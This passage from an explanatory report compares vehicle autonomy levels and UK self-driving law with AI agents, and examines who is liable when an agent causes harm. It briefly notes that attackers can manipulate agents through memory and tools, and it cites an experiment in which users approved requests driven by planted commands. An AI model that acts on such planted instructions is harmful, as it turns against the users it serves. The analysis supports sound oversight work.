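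This reverse transfer passes the test better than a single combined scale would, because it keeps the SAE levels for driving, where their conditions hold, and uses agency to describe the rest. An agent's problems also carry over to the car, and Eslami and Yu warn that memory, planning and access to tools give attackers more ways to manipulate a vehicle. In their design, an agent may propose a manoeuvre but cannot operate the controls, and a separate check applies fixed rules, such as limits on acceleration, before the car acts.

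A coding agent could have a similar check on which files it may change and whom it may contact. The check could not establish that a repair to a date function is correct, because no rule for that is as simple as one that detects when a car would come too close to another vehicle. Tests and people would still have to judge the quality of the agent's work.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below apply to a general-purpose agent that works without continuous human attention, such as the coding agent. A simpler agent with one task might meet more of the conditions.

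| Vehicle category | Verdict | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Amend | Assign it to one kind of task, and list the parts of that task |
| Level 5 | Drop | No typically skilled person provides a benchmark for every task |
| Operating domain | Amend | List the permitted tools, sites and actions, and test again when they change |
| Fallback-ready user | Amend | Require a pause before irreversible actions and a review for undetected errors |
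| Minimal risk condition | Amend | Define a safe stop for each kind of task, and name the harm it prevents |
| Driver | Drop | Several people and agents direct the work, so name who makes each decision |
| Passenger | Amend | Use it only if a named person or body has checked the agent |
| Supervisor | Amend | Slow the work or delay its effects enough for a person to intervene |
| Decider | Amend | Show the person evidence that the agent did not write |
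| Responder | Keep | The job is still to deal with an incident that the system cannot handle |
| Standby | Keep | The job is still to be available in time, with enough staff for the requests |
| Bystander | Amend | Use "third party", since the person may be far away and unaware of the agent |
| Cooperation, assistance, competition and confrontation | Keep | They depend on goals and responses, which do not require a road |
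| Horse and rider | Drop | The user has no continuous contact with the agent |

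## Assigning responsibility by category

A category that describes a relation well can still be a poor guide to who should answer for harm. A designer can use the label "fallback-ready" for an engineer to work out what the agent has to provide. If a court used the same label to decide who pays, the engineer could be liable for a mistake that the agent never reported. UK vehicle law includes categories of this kind, and some researchers want to do the same for agents.

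### When a car counts as self-driving

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

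The monitoring condition excludes any car that a driver has to watch, however well it drives. It would probably also exclude a robotaxi with a remote supervisor in Koopman's sense. A remote assistant who only answers the car's requests should not disqualify a robotaxi, because the assistant is not watching for a reason to intervene.

The result depends on where and when the car will drive, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in cities. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation lists the permitted locations and circumstances, and assigns every self-driving feature to either "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge" mode.

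### What the user-in-charge answers for

A user-in-charge is someone who sits in the car and could control it, but is not doing so because a feature of the first kind is on. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so she is not guilty if the car runs a red light while she is reading.

The immunity covers only the driving. She counts as the driver for other purposes, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. She has to pay road tolls, and she can be guilty of a parking offence if she chooses to get out and leave the car where it stopped. She loses the immunity altogether if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

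Some cars will have to be able to issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The government must impose requirements designed to ensure that:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough for that person to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally during the period, and gives another alert when it ends
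- the car deals safely with a user who does not respond.

Suppose the period is 10 seconds. If the car breaks the speed limit after 6 seconds, the user is still immune. If she takes over after 8 seconds and finds the car already speeding, she remains immune as long as she slows down as a careful and competent driver would. If she has done nothing after 14 seconds and the car runs a red light, she is normally liable, unless the offence happened because the car didn't deal safely with her failure to respond.

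A user who claims the immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period had not ended. She would probably need the car's records to do so. The length of the period matters a lot because takeover times vary widely.

### Who answers when nobody is in charge

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money, and be competent to do the job. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

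For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act lets the government set up a licensing scheme for operators. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, which would fill the gap left by a company that employs only deciders. The operator would need to use methods such as automatic alarms, because a car would no longer be travelling autonomously if an employee watched it with a hand on the brake.

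### The insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay compensation for deaths, injuries and most property damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the maker of a faulty sensor.

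Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist, causing £100,000 in losses, and a court finds the cyclist one quarter to blame for riding without lights. The robotaxi's insurer pays the cyclist £75,000. If the maker of the robotaxi's sensor is also liable for that amount, the insurer can recover it from the maker, but the cyclist does not have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute.

In some cases, the Act gives the car's occupants less protection than other victims. Someone who negligently lets a car start driving itself at an unsuitable time cannot claim from the insurer if that was the sole cause of the accident. A policy can also exclude cover for injuries to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. The insurer must still pay a stranger injured by the car, but it may recover the money from the person responsible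 for the software.

### What is in force in late 2026

The insurance rule has applied since April 2021, but the main scheme of the 2024 Act does not apply yet. A copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* up to date to 12 June 2026 still marks the part on authorisation as "prospective". The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. The government published draft principles in June 2026, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, confirmed in October in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament had yet to approve a final version. So no car can yet have an authorised feature, and nobody can yet be a user-in-charge.

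Some other provisions are already in effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that since 1 January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May. Restrictions on marketing automated vehicles begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, and the government plans to complete the regulations in late 2027.

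On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides in self-driving cars in London, with a licensed driver at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that the permit scheme remained unused. The driver also remains legally responsible for the journey, as Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* notes.

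These cars probably fall outside the insurance rule. The 2018 Act treats a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it, and the London drivers have to monitor theirs. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the driver's presence and role appear to rule out automatic payment. A victim might have to prove that the driver was negligent, that the car was defective, or both. The rule also covers only vehicles on an official list, a condition the firm does not discuss. A pedestrian hit by one of these cars may therefore have a harder claim than one hit by a future car with nobody at the wheel.

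### Liability for agents by level

In April 2025, Soder and colleagues proposed using five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. The levels depend on the range of the agent's work, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools and sites it can reach. As the level rises, liability moves from the user to the "developer", which includes anyone who trained the model, supplied the scaffolding or otherwise shaped what the agent can do. They would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that a victim does not have to work out which one made the mistake.

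They base this on their reading of UK vehicle law, and say that both Acts classify vehicles by level. The definitions in the Acts do not support that. The 2024 Act sets one threshold, the self-driving test, and then assigns duties by role. SAE levels do not match either step:

- Two Level 4 features can have different modes. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, but a private car that drives itself on motorways may have one, because someone in the driver's seat can take over.
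- Two Level 3 features can have different results. The SAE standard does not require a Level 3 car to deal safely with a person who ignores a request to take over, but the UK rules on transition demands do.

The proposal also uses "in charge" in the opposite sense to the Act. Soder and colleagues write that users are liable under the Act when they are in charge of the vehicle, and infer that users should be liable for agents when they are in charge of those. But the Act protects the "user-in-charge" from liability for the car's driving. Soder and colleagues describe this immunity correctly elsewhere, so the mistake does not affect their whole argument, but it does affect the rule of thumb they derive from the Act.

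That rule also conflicts with their own summary about when liability starts to move.

| Level of the agent | Liability in the summary | Liability in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Largely the user's | The user's |
| 3 | Begins to move to developers and integrators | The user's |
| 4 | Continues to move | Moves away from the user |
| 5 | Developers and providers bear more | Moves away from the user |

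Responsibility at Level 3 is therefore unsettled. If a Level 3 agent ordered £10,000 of the wrong stock, its user would bear the loss under the main text but could share it with the developer under the summary. Many disputes could involve agents in this middle range, whose users have some control but not enough to prevent every mistake.

The principle that people should answer for what they can control still holds despite both problems. Soder and colleagues want courts to use the levels to judge whether each party took reasonable care, which is more flexible than assigning fixed shares of liability. They also suggest that strict liability, where someone pays even after taking every reasonable precaution, may suit Level 5 agents and could suit some Level 4 agents, but is unlikely to suit others.

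Soder and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The 2024 Act had not yet been applied on the road when they wrote, so there was little evidence that its incentives work. Researchers also lack a reliable way to measure an agent's level. Stricter liability might discourage small companies from developing agents, though it might also encourage work on safety. Most seriously, users may choose a very autonomous agent carelessly if they expect the developer to pay for the damage. Soder and colleagues therefore want users to remain responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent with care, even at Level 5.

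A threshold and a list of roles, as in the Act, would fit agents better than five steps. An agent could cross the threshold for a particular kind of task if its user doesn't have to monitor it. Above the threshold, the user would answer for choosing a suitable agent, giving it a lawful task and responding to its requests, and a named company would answer for the rest. But the UK scheme also depends on prior authorisation and compulsory insurance, and agents have no equivalent of either.

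### Certificates for an agent's level

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could provide part of that missing authorisation. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment.

To obtain a certificate, the developer would submit an "autonomy case" to an independent body. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent does not exceed the stated level, similar to the safety case for a nuclear plant or an aircraft. The body would check the case, for example with an assisted evaluation, before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it when a change to the agent or its environment, such as a new model or access to more tools, could affect the level.

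A certificate would give a court a dated record of what the developer had claimed. If a developer certified an agent as Level 4, with its user as approver, and the agent then transferred money without approval, the certificate would be good evidence against the developer.

A certificate would be less useful for assigning responsibility when the agent did what the certificate described and still caused harm, because a certificate limits the agent's autonomy but does not establish that the agent's work is correct. It would also not cover safeguards that depend on people other than the user, such as the administrator's approval of first contacts.

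### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

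The sole operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

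The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and she neglected that duty. But long periods of supervision make inattention likely, and Uber had designed both the job and the car. The strongest reason to apply the term is that only Vasquez went to court as a defendant.

The UK's 2024 Act would not have protected her. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene, so the car was not travelling autonomously and she would not have been a user-in-charge. The drivers of London's new self-driving taxis do the same kind of job and also have no immunity.

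Koopman thinks it unjust to scapegoat an operator when the way a company runs its system makes a mistake inevitable. He allows exceptions, such as an operator who arrives for work intoxicated and deliberately evades the company's checks. But he argues that victims should not have to separate human error from product defects. They should have the same remedy as if a person had been operating the machine, and the manufacturer and the operating company should split the cost. The 2018 Act does much the same for cars that drive themselves, but it leaves out supervised cars, where human and machine error are hardest to separate.

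Assigning liability by level could create moral crumple zones for agents. Soder and colleagues expect developers to add features such as payment approval to reduce their own liability, and consider this an advantage. That is true if users examine the requests, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that many do not. A developer could add an approval button that prevents little harm and still use it to argue that the user was in control. Courts should give such a button no weight until the developer shows how often people in the user's position catch a harmful request.

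### The law that applies to agents today

No general law assigns liability for agents by level. Courts apply the ordinary rules of contract, negligence and product liability, which give companies little room to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they were careless or whether the system caused the harm at all.

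The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided that it is likely. The test does not depend on an agent's autonomy level.

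The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A person could therefore claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose agent corrupted its accounts could not. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and free, open-source software supplied non-commercially. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made some negligence claims easier.

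Whether an agent counts as its user is a separate question. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argues that the agent acts for the customer and so has the customer's permissions. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed its permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity appealed. The ruling suggests that users cannot always pass their own rights on to an agent, but it is preliminary and concerns access to a website, so it does not settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

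### Applying the rules to the invented case

Suppose the robotaxi proposes a path too close to the delivery van, the remote assistant approves it, and the car breaks the van's mirror and injures its driver. In Britain, with the whole scheme in force, the insurer would pay for the injury and the mirror. The rider would commit no driving offence, because the car would have no user-in-charge. The licensed operator would have to account for how it trained the assistant and responded to the crash, and the self-driving entity for the car's choice of path. The taxi driver could not claim for his lost fare, because it is neither an injury nor damage to property.

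If a human is at the wheel, as in London's present service, the van driver would probably have to show that the person driving the car was negligent or that the car was defective.

The coding agent is a harder case. Suppose its repair makes the date library accept 29 February 1900, and the maintainer does not notice. A shop that uses the library sends out wrong invoices and loses £5,000.

| Rule | Who would answer | Difficulty |
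|---|---|---|
| Liability by level, if the agent is Level 4 | Mostly the "developer" | The model's developer has never heard of the library |
| Insurance on the UK model | The insurer of whoever runs the agent | Nobody has to buy such insurance |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, for this loss | The loss is purely financial |
| Negligence | Possibly the accounting company | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |

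The accounting company had the most control over this mistake. It chose the agent, decided which projects the agent could contact, and could have had an employee read the change before it went out. Yet the company does not clearly fit into either of Soder and colleagues' two groups. It uses the agent, but its administrator also shapes what the agent can do, which could make the company a developer.

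The maintainer is the most likely moral crumple zone. She was the last person to approve the change, her name is on the library, and the shop can find her more easily than it can find the company behind the agent. But she was unpaid, had not asked for the repair, and had no access to the agent's instructions or test record. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, which may protect her from having to pay, but users can still blame her in public. If the pull request named the company and the employee who reviewed the change, and included the test record, the shop would at least know who else to contact.
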